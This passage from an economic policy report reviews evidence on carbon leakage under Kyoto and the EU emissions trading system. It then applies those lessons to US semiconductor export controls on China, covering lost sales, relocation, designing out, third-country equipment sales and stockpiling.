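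That figure is still in dispute. A Kyoto target applied to a whole country, so researchers cannot compare heavily regulated industries with lightly regulated ones in the same country, and other economic shocks may explain part of the result. Aichele and Felbermayr also had to assume that countries with targets adopted stricter policies, which they concede is hard to test. Another of their papers, *Estimating the Effects of Kyoto on Bilateral Trade Flows Using Matching Econometrics*, found that the protocol reduced the exports of countries with targets by 13–14%. That effect is surprisingly large for policies that cost most firms little, which strengthens the suspicion that something else changed at the same time.

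### Trade and investment under emissions trading

The EU emissions trading system is easier to study because it puts an observable price on the emissions of particular plants. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) used four measures of how strict the system was for each industry. They looked for effects on the value of trade and on its embodied carbon, the emissions from making the traded goods, and found no evidence of leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three trade studies and also found an average effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant.

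Verde (2020), in *The impact of the EU emissions trading system on competitiveness*, surveyed the econometric studies and found no evidence of significant leakage or of widespread harm to regulated firms. But most of the evidence came from 2005 to 2012, the system's first two trading periods, and few studies had looked at long-term investment. Kuusi and Wang (2022), in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used newer OECD data that include the carbon intensity of trade and concluded that the system had caused leakage, though Chen and colleagues describe the amount as small.

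A multinational company could shift emissions without any visible change in its sales by producing more at its plants outside the EU. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) looked for this in emissions that companies reported by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit organisation, from 2007 to 2014, and found no significant shift. In China, where several regions ran pilot trading systems before the national one began, two studies found that regulated firms moved emissions to unregulated sister companies. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, firms reduced emissions at their unregulated sites as well.

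Studies of investment provide the clearest evidence of leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies and found a significant increase in investment outside the regulated areas. Nicolas Koch and Houdou Basse Mama found the effect among German multinationals, and Simone Borghesi and colleagues found it among Italian firms. The effect was stronger in industries that trade a lot and in those that can move cheaply. It appeared around China's pilot carbon markets within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

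These studies count subsidiaries or the value of investments, which can't be converted into a leakage rate because a new foreign subsidiary might run a warehouse or a steel furnace. Chen and colleagues also discuss a study by Filippo D'Arcangelo and Marzio Galeotti that found investment leakage in polluting industries but a small effect overall. The Chinese results may overstate how much leakage a national carbon price would cause, because moving to a neighboring province is much easier than moving to another country.

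Electricity is the one sector where forecasts and measurements broadly agree. Studies of the permit system in the north-eastern United States found that power stations outside the system generated more when it started. Many of these stations were efficient gas plants, so some of the power that replaced local coal was cleaner, and total emissions could fall despite the leakage.

### Leakage rates from energy prices

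Most of these studies test whether leakage occurred but don't estimate a rate. Misch and Wingender, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, set out to measure one using energy prices, because carbon prices had varied too little. Energy prices differ far more among countries and industries, largely because of taxes, and a tax on a factory's gas raises its costs much as a carbon price does. Their data cover 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015.

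A 10% rise in an industry's energy price reduced its emissions by about 5.2% and the carbon in its exports by about 3.2%. The carbon in imports hardly changed. Misch and Wingender turned these results into a leakage rate by assuming that people abroad still consume as much carbon as before, so that other countries emit whatever the regulated country no longer exports:

leakage rate = (fall in carbon exports + rise in carbon imports) ÷ fall in domestic emissions

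In Germany, for example, the sectors in the study emitted about 456 million tonnes a year. German exports contained 154 million tonnes and imports contained 217 million. A 10% rise in energy prices would cut domestic emissions by about 23.8 million tonnes, reduce the carbon in exports by 4.9 million and increase the carbon in imports by 0.3 million. The leakage rate is therefore 5.3 ÷ 23.8, or 22%.

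The unweighted average for all countries was 25%. Because Misch and Wingender apply the same price responses everywhere, the differences among countries come from how much carbon each one trades compared with how much it emits:

| Economy | Carbon in exports relative to domestic emissions | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 7% |
| China | 22% | 14% |
| 15 western European countries as one bloc | 22% | 15% |
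| Germany | 34% | 22% |
| Austria | 57% | 38% |
| Luxembourg | 65% | 44% |

The European bloc has a lower leakage rate than any of its 15 members, whose rates run from 18% to 44%. If Austria acts alone and loses an order to a German factory, the German emissions count as leakage, but they don't if Germany also takes part. The bloc's lower rate supports the models' predictions about coalition size, although it follows from how leakage is counted, and Misch and Wingender did not observe a coalition as it grew.

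Their results may also explain why other studies found so little leakage. Almost all the leakage came from lost exports, which a study of imports alone could miss. But the assumption about foreign consumption excludes the energy-price channel, so the true rate could be considerably higher for an economy large enough to move world fuel prices, such as the United States.

More recent estimates of leakage through trade are somewhat lower. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, studied cement and steel plants and estimated that an extra dollar on the carbon price cuts a plant's emissions by 1.3%. They roughly calculated that leakage offset about 13% of the reduction.

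*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated separate leakage rates for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because a minority of cases had very high rates, especially basic metals and industries in small open economies. Carbon taxes and permit systems increased the volume of imports and their carbon intensity. Support for clean technology tended to make imports less carbon-intensive.

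In *Carbon leakage and international cooperation*, Schroeder and Stracca compared countries' territorial emissions, which are released within their borders, with their consumption emissions, which are released anywhere in the world to produce what their people consume. Carbon taxes significantly reduced territorial emissions from about three years after their introduction, but had no significant effect on consumption emissions. In countries that trade less than average, both fell. This pattern fits leakage, but Schroeder and Stracca did not measure emissions abroad, and the lack of a statistically significant effect on consumption emissions does not show that the effect was zero.

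The average measured leakage rates of 13%, 14% and 25% are not far below the mean forecast of 27%, and they exclude leakage through energy prices. The gap between forecasts and measurements is therefore smaller than early studies of the EU system suggested.

### Why measured leakage is often low

The simplest explanation is that most carbon prices were low. The plants that Teusch and colleagues studied paid an average of $1.40 a tonne in January 2015 and $11 at the end of 2021. A cost that small rarely justifies changing suppliers, let alone moving a factory. Naegele and Zaklan suggest that the barriers to leakage, including transport and trade costs, were larger than the costs the EU system imposed.

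Many firms did not pay even the low price on most of their emissions. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) reports that free permits have covered more than 90% of the EU's industrial emissions. Producers of metals, minerals, chemicals and paper often received more permits than they needed. The rules for deciding which industries were at risk of leakage were broad. According to the European Commission's *Carbon leakage*, the current list still includes 63 sectors and subsectors, which produce about 94% of the industrial emissions in the system.

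Free permits may not prevent leakage if they do not depend on output, because a firm could cut production, sell its spare permits and let a foreign rival fill the orders. Free permits tied to output, as under benchmarking, work like a subsidy for producing at home. A study that finds no leakage where firms receive these permits has therefore measured the combined effect of the carbon price and the subsidy.

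Some firms also received permits free and charged their customers for them. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 industries made windfall profits of €26–46 billion between 2008 and 2019, partly by doing this. Firms that can raise prices without losing many customers probably face weak foreign competition, so some of the free permits may have gone to industries that were never likely to leave.

Leakage is also hard to detect because companies replace large plants only every few decades, while many studies cover less than ten years. Changes in demand, recessions and electricity prices affect trade far more than a small carbon price does, and industry-wide figures can hide what individual firms do. Leakage through world fuel prices is even harder to detect because it affects every country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

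Low prices can't be the whole explanation, since investment left the Chinese pilot regions when the carbon price was $5 a tonne. One possible reason is that firms that use energy inefficiently pay more for carbon per unit of output. Firms may also respond to the carbon price they expect when a new plant opens rather than today's price.

### Higher prices and fewer free permits

The conditions that kept leakage low in Europe are ending. Frontier Economics' *A turning point* (2026) notes that the market has absorbed most of the surplus permits and that, under current rules, the supply of new ones would fall to zero towards the end of the 2030s. The EU is also phasing out free permits between 2026 and 2034 for industries covered by its new border charge. Studies of periods with low carbon prices and generous free permits provide little evidence of what firms will do when they must pay a high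 price for every tonne.

The first evidence from the new period comes from Willemaers (2025), *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, which studied the EU's sharp cut in free permits in 2021. Plants that lost many permits reduced their emissions more than plants that lost few. Willemaers could not observe what the same companies did at plants outside the system, so the study neither establishes nor rules out leakage.

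A higher carbon price does not necessarily raise the leakage *rate*, because it can increase both the emissions cut at home and the rise abroad. If one policy cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and a stricter one cuts them by 500, both with 10% leakage, emissions abroad rise by 10 tonnes under the first and 50 under the second. The rate could still jump if the price becomes high enough for many firms to relocate, and past data cannot show how high that is if prices never reached it.

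### Lessons for measuring chip leakage

What would have happened without the policy is harder to estimate for chips than for carbon. Researchers who study the EU system can compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones, but those who study chip controls have no similar country without controls to compare with China. Demand for AI computing has grown enormously since October 2022, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to support domestic chipmakers. Comparing Chinese chip output before and after the controls would mix these influences with the effect of the controls, much as the estimated effect of a Kyoto target may include other changes in the same country.

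Comparisons among products are more promising. A researcher could compare chips or machines just above a control threshold with those just below it, or compare a supplier's sales of the same item to China and to other countries. The weakness of these comparisons is that the controls also affect products they don't restrict. A buyer who cannot get the best chip may order more of the permitted one, and a supplier may divert to China what it would have sold elsewhere. Misch and Wingender's use of energy taxes suggests another approach, studying older supply cuts that affected buyers in a similar way.

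The gap between forecasts and measurements is a reason to be cautious about both. Forecasts can include every channel of leakage but depend on assumed elasticities, while measurements avoid those assumptions but capture only what the data record. Customs figures would miss smuggled chips, rented computing and chips made in China, just as studies of imports missed leakage from lost exports.

Exemptions from export controls, like free carbon permits, can hide how much leakage a policy would cause without them. If the United States licenses many sales, China has little need of replacements, so low leakage in that period doesn't show how much would occur if the licences stopped. Low measured carbon leakage also gives little reason to expect low chip leakage, because most of the carbon policies that economists have studied raised costs by a few per cent at most, while an export ban removes the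 supplier altogether.

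## Lost sales and relocation in the chip industry

A carbon price raises a firm's costs on everything it makes, so the firm is at a disadvantage in every market where its rivals do not pay that price. An export control closes one market but leaves production costs unchanged. An American chip company that can no longer sell to Shanghai can still offer the same chip at the same price in Texas or Seoul. Its disadvantage exists only in China, where lowering its price cannot recover any of the sales the law forbids.

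Losing sales in China can eventually lead to lost sales elsewhere, because chip companies spend heavily on design before they sell anything. *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that these fixed costs make access to a large market essential. Suppose a company spends $4 billion designing a chip that costs $2,000 to make. If it sells a million chips, the average cost is $6,000. Without the 200,000 it would have sold in China, the average is $7,000. Each additional chip still costs $2,000 to make, so the company need not raise its price, but it has less profit to spend on the next design. A rival that wins the Chinese orders can spread its own design costs over more chips.

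Controls can also affect other markets more directly. Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, studied the restrictions the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended. But they exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

### When a lost sale is leakage

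Under a carbon price, a lost sale usually causes some leakage, because the rival that wins the order emits carbon to fill it. Under an export control, leakage occurs only if China obtains a replacement because of the control, so a firm can lose a sale without any leakage. Leakage can also occur even if the American firm finds another buyer.

| | China goes without | The control leads China to obtain a replacement |
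|---|---|---|
| The American firm resells the goods elsewhere | No lost sale, no leakage | Leakage without a lost sale |
| The American firm finds no other buyer | Lost sale without leakage | Lost sale and leakage |

The bottom right case is the worst for American competitiveness. If nobody fills the Chinese order, an American firm has less money for research, but no rival has more. *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this point against critics who count lost profits. It argues that missing a sale matters less than letting foreign competitors take it, which could help China develop substitutes that later displace American products.

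*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) uses an economic model to estimate the effects of a complete break between the American chip industry and China. US firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while firms in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan, Japan and mainland China would together gain about $71 billion, or 92% of the American loss. This 92% is not a chip leakage rate for the present controls, because a complete break would include ordinary chips that many countries can make, and because the figures are in dollars rather than computing capacity.

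### Revenue, profits and jobs

The most detailed evidence on American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses the US government's export control lists, chiefly the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that firms need a licence to supply. Crosignani and colleagues compared the American suppliers of newly listed Chinese companies with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after.

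In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. Over the following years, their revenue was 8.6% lower than that of comparable firms, and they employed 6.6% fewer people. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that firms cut staff before investment.

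The suppliers also lost business that the controls allowed. They ended 50–75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. In the three years after a listing, affected firms did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

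These results cover all industries, and the company accounts end in 2022, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the broad controls that began that October. Those controls also restrict sales of a type of product to a whole country, whereas a listing restricts sales to one customer. For the estimates based on accounts, Crosignani and colleagues dropped 17 cases in which a customer's first listing had not caused the supplier's largest share price fall. This could exaggerate the average effect, although they report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

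Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, used monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare chips and chipmaking equipment under US controls with other products and destinations. The controls cut US chip exports to China by 21% but had no statistically significant effect on US equipment exports, even as equipment exports from other countries grew. They calculate that an export tax of only about 4–7% would have reduced chip exports as much. The controls cover advanced chips, which trade statistics combine with many ordinary chips that remained legal to sell, and this helps explain why the equivalent tax is so low for a ban. Customs data also record where a shipment starts, so an Nvidia processor that leaves from Taiwan does not count as a US export.

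Equipment makers' financial accounts show no obvious loss of sales. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, found that the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue from China faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. But Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls, so some of these sales replaced later ones. Equipment makers also told Reinsch and colleagues (2024), who wrote *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, that their sales in China would have grown much faster if Chinese customers had not been turning to other suppliers.

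Nvidia lost billions of dollars to export controls in 2025, but its revenue grew by more than it lost. In April the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments. Its total revenue for the quarter was still $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier. Licensed Hopper sales recovered $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping.

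### Reselling the chips elsewhere

Lost Chinese orders may cost AI chip companies little, because customers outside China have wanted more AI chips than manufacturers could supply. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell a chip it cannot sell in China to the next customer. If the Chinese buyer would have paid $25,000 and the next customer pays $24,000, Nvidia loses $1,000 rather than $25,000. The January 2026 licensing policy reflects the same shortage. It requires that Chinese sales not delay American orders, which would have little purpose if capacity were plentiful.

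CSIS similarly argues that demand for chipmaking equipment depends on how many chips the world wants, so if Chinese factories cannot make advanced chips, factories elsewhere will buy the machines to make them. In July 2024 the chief financial officer of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, told investors that the company forecasts sales from global demand for wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, regardless of where the factories are. On this view, the controls moved demand for advanced tools to places such as Taiwan and the United States, while China bought more of the older ones.

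Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers failed to find new customers, which seems to contradict this. But most of their data come from before the AI boom and from industries with no comparable shortage. The H20 is a better counterexample. Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance to satisfy the rules for China, so customers who could buy better chips had little use for it. A company can therefore redirect factory capacity, or a chip it sells worldwide, much more easily than stock it has already built for China.

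The argument also depends on the shortage, because each refused order becomes lost revenue again if supply catches up with demand. Reselling the chip elsewhere does not prevent leakage either, since China may still find a replacement. However, a worldwide shortage can limit leakage because foreign suppliers with full order books have fewer chips to divert to China.

### Research and patents

Researchers disagree about whether the controls have made American firms innovate less. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the think tank CSIS by visiting fellow Andreas Schumacher, found no sign of harm. He used the earnings calls of the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares to decide which ones the controls had affected. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

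| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 listing of Huawei | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Patent applications take 18 months to become public, so the study has no patent figures for the later period. Schumacher's first explanation for the 68% is the boom in AI data centres. The controls targeted the products these data centres need, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the boom. Research spending might have grown even more without the controls, and a comparison with makers of other kinds of chip cannot show whether it would have. The sample may also overrepresent successful firms, because it consists of companies in the index at the end of September 2024, after the period he studied.

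Studies of the Entity List suggest the opposite. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched firms with similar ones and compared how they changed after a listing. Innovation fell at the American suppliers and rose at the listed Chinese firms. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, also found that innovation fell at the 160 publicly traded American suppliers they identified. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that sanctions in a technology field reduced patenting in that field by US firms with Chinese collaborators. This suggests that controls can hurt research by depriving firms of research partners as well as customers.

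These findings are compatible with the CSIS figures. The matched studies better isolate the effect of a listing on an ordinary supplier, while the CSIS study covers large chip companies. The large companies hit by the 2022 controls had fast-growing revenue outside China to pay for research, so lost Chinese sales have not visibly reduced research so far at the companies that matter most to AI. If growth outside China slowed, the lost sales could begin to reduce their research.

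Rivals gain scale only if they win the orders. Liu and colleagues found that shares in the listed firms' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48% relative to the market, while shares in their American suppliers fell by 2.93%, so investors evidently expected some business to move. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This finding is closer to evidence of leakage than any figure for American profits, but a count of suppliers doesn't show how much they delivered or whether their products were as good.

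### Designing out American parts

A foreign company can sometimes avoid US export controls by removing American technology from its products. Reinsch and colleagues use "designing out" to mean replacing US technology with comparable products from China or third countries, and "designing around" to mean developing a new method that makes the restricted technology unnecessary.

The incentive comes partly from the "de minimis" rule, which applies US controls to a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a certain share of its value, typically 10% or 25%. Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $10 million and contains $3 million of controlled American parts. At a 25% threshold, the maker needs a US licence. If it replaces $1 million of those parts with Japanese ones, the share falls to 20% and the rule no longer applies. For some equipment, including certain lithography tools, the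 threshold is zero, so the maker would have to remove every controlled part. Even then, the Foreign Direct Product Rule may cover the machine.

One person in the industry told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components and advertising its products as outside US jurisdiction, and that the practice was widespread. Others said foreign suppliers had warned Chinese customers that future US rules made American firms risky. This evidence comes from interviews, often with companies that would like looser controls, and two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the work. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that public data are too scarce to estimate how much designing out has occurred.

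Buyers can also start the process, even before any control applies to them. According to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites, the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, a project that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time. It was responding to the United States cutting off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips in 2018. But China had set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment, so some of this replacement would have happened without any controls.

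Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* cites an older case, in which foreign makers of commercial communications satellites designed American parts out of their products from the late 1990s. CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* argues that tighter controls in the 1980s drove American machine tool companies out of business, but this evidence is weaker because those companies were also losing customers to Japanese competitors at the time. Satellite makers could replace American parts one at a time, whereas the Hinrich Foundation doubts that any country can soon make chips or chipmaking equipment entirely without US technology.

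Designing out can undo the effect of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, because each supplier that escapes the rule by removing its American technology pushes the leakage rate back up. But if a toolmaker replaces an American part in a machine that China could already buy, the American parts maker loses a sale and China gains no replacement supply.

### Moving production abroad

A steelmaker can escape a carbon price by moving a mill to a country without one, but a chip or equipment company can escape an export control by moving a factory only if the control depends on where the goods are made or shipped from. AI chip companies had little American production to move, because Nvidia and its main competitors already relied on factories in Taiwan. Equipment makers had more to gain from moving, because early controls often applied only to goods leaving the United States.

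CSIS measured the shift by dividing the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China by the value of all chipmaking equipment exported there from the United States. If the companies made every machine they sold to China in American factories, the ratio would be close to 1. It rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020, and from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024. Exports from the United States were therefore equal to about nine tenths of the value of these companies' sales to China in 2016 and about a third in 2024.

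Some of the shift was clearly a response to the controls. Industry sources told CSIS that much of it began as a legal way to avoid them. In 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect tools from its California factory and that the company also manufactured in Israel and Singapore. The industry sources also said that Chinese customers have more recently required suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

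The companies' new factories are harder to explain. KLA and Applied Materials have committed to major expansions in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its largest manufacturing site in Malaysia. Both countries offered lower costs, tax incentives and an established electronics industry long before the controls, and many of the toolmakers' customers are in Asia. Avoiding the controls also became a weaker motive in October 2022. Reinsch and colleagues explain that the rules issued that month cover US-origin goods wherever they are, so American toolmakers cannot escape them simply by using factories abroad. A company might still expand overseas to satisfy Chinese customers or to protect itself against future rules.

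A comparison with other destinations could help separate these motives. If companies moved mainly to save money, their sales to Taiwan and South Korea should also have outgrown US exports there. The gap between sales and exports should have widened much more for China than for the other two if the controls were the main cause. The CSIS ratio covers only China, so it shows how far production for that market has shifted but not how much of the shift the controls caused.

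Relocation is leakage only if it gives China something the control would otherwise have denied. Suppose a rule stops KLA from shipping an inspection machine from California, but the company legally ships the same model from Singapore. China then gets a full replacement, and KLA keeps the sale. If the machine was never restricted and KLA builds it in Singapore because labour is cheaper, California may lose jobs, but there is no leakage.

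## Sales by third countries after US controls

Foreign companies can replace American goods with their own, even if no American firm moves abroad. The closest thing to a leakage study for chips is *Throwing sand in the chips*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, Bonnet and colleagues measured exports to China from the US and six other economies (the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) after each round of US controls.

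Their most striking result is that third countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. It is harder to determine how much of that increase is leakage.

### How the study works

The data cover monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024, although the series for Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan end a few months earlier. Bonnet and colleagues selected 32 product codes from the international customs classification: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and other components, and two for wafers and related materials. They studied four waves of controls on all buyers in China, and they excluded listings of individual companies. The June 2020 wave affected one chip code and the August 2022 wave affected five. The October 2022 and November 2023 waves each affected 11 chip codes and five equipment codes.

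The method is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose EU exports of a controlled machine to China rise by 50% after a control, while exports to other countries rise by 10%. Exports to China have then risen by about 36% relative to exports elsewhere (1.50 ÷ 1.10). Some of that increase may be because China is buying more of everything. If exports of uncontrolled products to China have risen by 10% relative to exports elsewhere, adjusting for this leaves an estimated effect of about 24% from the control (1.36 ÷ 1.10).

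| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no significant change | −21.6% |
| EU | +139.2% | no significant change |
| Japan | +65.0% | −16.3% |
| Singapore | +93.9% | +36.7% |
| South Korea | no significant change | no significant change |
| Malaysia | no significant change | no significant change |
| Taiwan | −37.7% | −25.8% |
| All six third countries | +66.2% | no significant change |

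The falls in US and Japanese chip exports meet only the loosest usual standard for statistical significance. The increase in equipment exports is much more certain statistically. These exports barely changed in the first seven months after a control, then rose steeply. The October 2022 controls raised them by 28% and the November 2023 controls by 74%.

Bonnet and colleagues also converted these changes into equivalent taxes and subsidies. They divided each percentage change by 5, a standard estimate of the percentage change in manufactured exports when their cost changes by 1%. The 21.6% fall in US chip exports is equivalent to a 4.3% export tax, or 7.2% using a second estimate of the fall, 36.1%. The 66.2% increase in third countries' equipment exports is equivalent to a 13.2% export subsidy, or 4.5% using the average increase among sellers that were already exporting. Dividing by a constant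 is a rough method for changes this large.

### Why the foreign gain is not a leakage rate

Calculating a leakage rate for chip controls requires an estimate of the supply they denied. For equipment, the obvious measure is the fall in US exports, but the study found no significant fall, and its central estimate was a 19% rise. The $11.45 billion therefore can't be converted into a leakage rate by dividing it by a measured US loss.

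The controls may still have denied China some machines, because US sales might have grown much faster without them. Suppose they would have grown by an extra $3 billion. If $2 billion of the foreign gain replaced those missing American machines, and the rest came from factories that would have bought European and Japanese machines anyway, the leakage rate would be 67%. If none of the gain replaced American machines, the rate would be zero, but the export statistics would be the same.

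There is some evidence that toolmakers in third countries took over sales that American firms lost. The EU's share of China's equipment imports grew in 2023 and 2024 while the American share shrank, and Reinsch and colleagues argue that third-country toolmakers used the US controls to win Chinese customers. But China's total equipment imports also nearly doubled between December 2022 and December 2023, and the total would have changed little if third-country firms had only taken over American orders. China was building many chip factories under plans that predated the controls, and those factories needed machines from every supplier.

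Bonnet and colleagues could only partly remove the effect of this building boom. The equipment codes they used include vacuum pumps, fans and filters, which many other industries also buy. A wave of new chip factories would increase imports of specialised chipmaking machines far more than imports of fans, so comparing the two could wrongly attribute the boom's effect to the controls. When they allowed for monthly changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, the 66% increase fell to 37%, or from $11.45 billion to about $6.4 billion on the same base. They could not allow for Chinese demand for each product, because every third country faced the same US control at the same time.

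The main product code for chipmaking machines also covers both the advanced tools that governments restrict and older tools that make ordinary chips and remained legal to sell. Chinese customers who could not get the most advanced lithography machines reportedly bought more of the older models still available. An older machine replaces a restricted one only to the extent that it can do the same work.

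Even the nationality of the sellers is uncertain. Some of Singapore's 94% increase may be sales by American toolmakers with factories there.

### Stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese controls

Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking and inspection equipment on 31 March 2023 and enforced them from 23 July. The Netherlands announced restrictions in March, which took effect on 1 September. So Chinese chipmakers had several months' warning that they might also lose access to their main alternatives to American suppliers.

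Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, estimated that from April 2023 Dutch exports of chipmaking machines to China were nearly four times what they would otherwise have been, and that Japanese exports were about 80% higher until Japan's controls began. The value of exports rose mainly because prices rose, and the number of machines did not change significantly. Buyers may have paid more for the same machines or chosen more expensive ones. In either case, the rise in export value can overstate the increase in the number of machines.

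This rush may explain why the effect in the Joint Research Centre study came so late. The eighth month after the October 2022 controls was June 2023, when Chinese buyers were hurrying to beat the Japanese and Dutch deadlines. Bonnet and colleagues name fear of further restrictions as one reason for the increase.

Stockpiling moves a country's purchases earlier but doesn't necessarily increase the total. Suppose a chipmaker plans to buy ten Dutch machines a year for three years but buys all 30 in the first year. Dutch exports triple and then fall to zero, and after three years the chipmaker has as many machines as it planned. The study's data stop in August 2024, so they could include much of the surge and miss a later fall.

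Japan's equipment exports to China did not fall when the new controls took effect. *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, compares Japan's exports to China with its exports to 42 countries that kept easier licensing. Equipment exports to China were about 21% higher between the announcement and enforcement of the controls, and about 75% higher in the five months after enforcement.

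The total is misleading because it combines categories of equipment whose imports moved in different directions. Chinese import data divide the main equipment code into ten categories. Imports of one type of thin-film coating machine from Japan fell by about 65% after enforcement. Imports of one class of Japanese lithography machine rose fivefold, and Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were older, unrestricted models for making power chips for electric cars. Imports of one category of Dutch lithography machine rose sixfold after the Dutch restriction began, because ASML was allowed to keep shipping some models until the end of 2023.

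### An estimate that points the other way

Hayakawa's study reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about US controls. It finds that US exports of chipmaking machines to China fell by 63% after October 2022. Dutch exports fell by 61% when the spring 2023 rush is counted separately, and Japanese exports did not change significantly. The US controls therefore appear to have reduced Dutch exports as well. Hayakawa suggests that Dutch machines contain more American technology than Japanese ones and so are more likely to fall under US rules.

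The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. Hayakawa compares China's suppliers with one another, product by product and month by month, so a Chinese building boom that increases orders from every supplier can't affect the result. But the method measures gains and losses relative to other suppliers, so if American sales fall by 20% and everyone else's rise by 20%, the American loss looks larger than it was. Hayakawa acknowledges that sales diverted to other countries could exaggerate the estimated US decline.

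The two studies also cover different periods and products. Hayakawa's data end in September 2023, before the wave of controls that had the largest effect in the Joint Research Centre study. His equipment estimates use only the main product code for chipmaking machines.

Hayakawa's method better separates the effect of the controls from that of Chinese demand, while the Joint Research Centre study covers more of the relevant period. Together they suggest that stockpiling and factory building account for much of the increase in foreign equipment sales. Neither study can show how much of the rest replaced American machines. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino's later summary of their work, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026), concluded that controls imposed by one country may change who supplies China more than they limit what it gets. That is plausible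 for equipment, but their data don't establish it.

### Why chips and equipment differ

Hayakawa notes that two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominate the market for advanced AI chips, and that Nvidia has its flagship chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. In 2019, only Taiwan and South Korea could make the most advanced chips. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers much of what their factories produce, so few suppliers outside China are free to fill a Chinese order. With so little supply from rivals, the formula for a supply cut gives low leakage unless China's own industry can expand.

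Japanese and European firms compete with American ones to sell several of the many kinds of machine a chip factory needs. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* lists the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as controlling key points in the supply chain, which limits what the United States can achieve alone. But only the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, so Chinese buyers have had no other seller since exports of them to China were banned in 2019.

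Bonnet and colleagues offer a different explanation. China can make many chips itself but still depends on imported machines, so a chip shortage leads to more domestic production and an equipment shortage leads to more imports. The two explanations are compatible, but if theirs is right, flat chip exports from third countries would not mean low leakage, because China would be making the replacements itself.

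The flat total is also weak evidence about AI chips, because it consists mostly of ordinary chips that nobody needed to replace. The 32 codes also exclude the one Hayakawa uses to look for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. Taiwan's exports to China under that code rose by about 26% in value and 40% in quantity after the August 2022 controls. Hayakawa attributes this to the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the US limits. Sales of these chips, like the licensed Hopper sales of 2026, were not leakage, because they reduced how much supply the controls denied.

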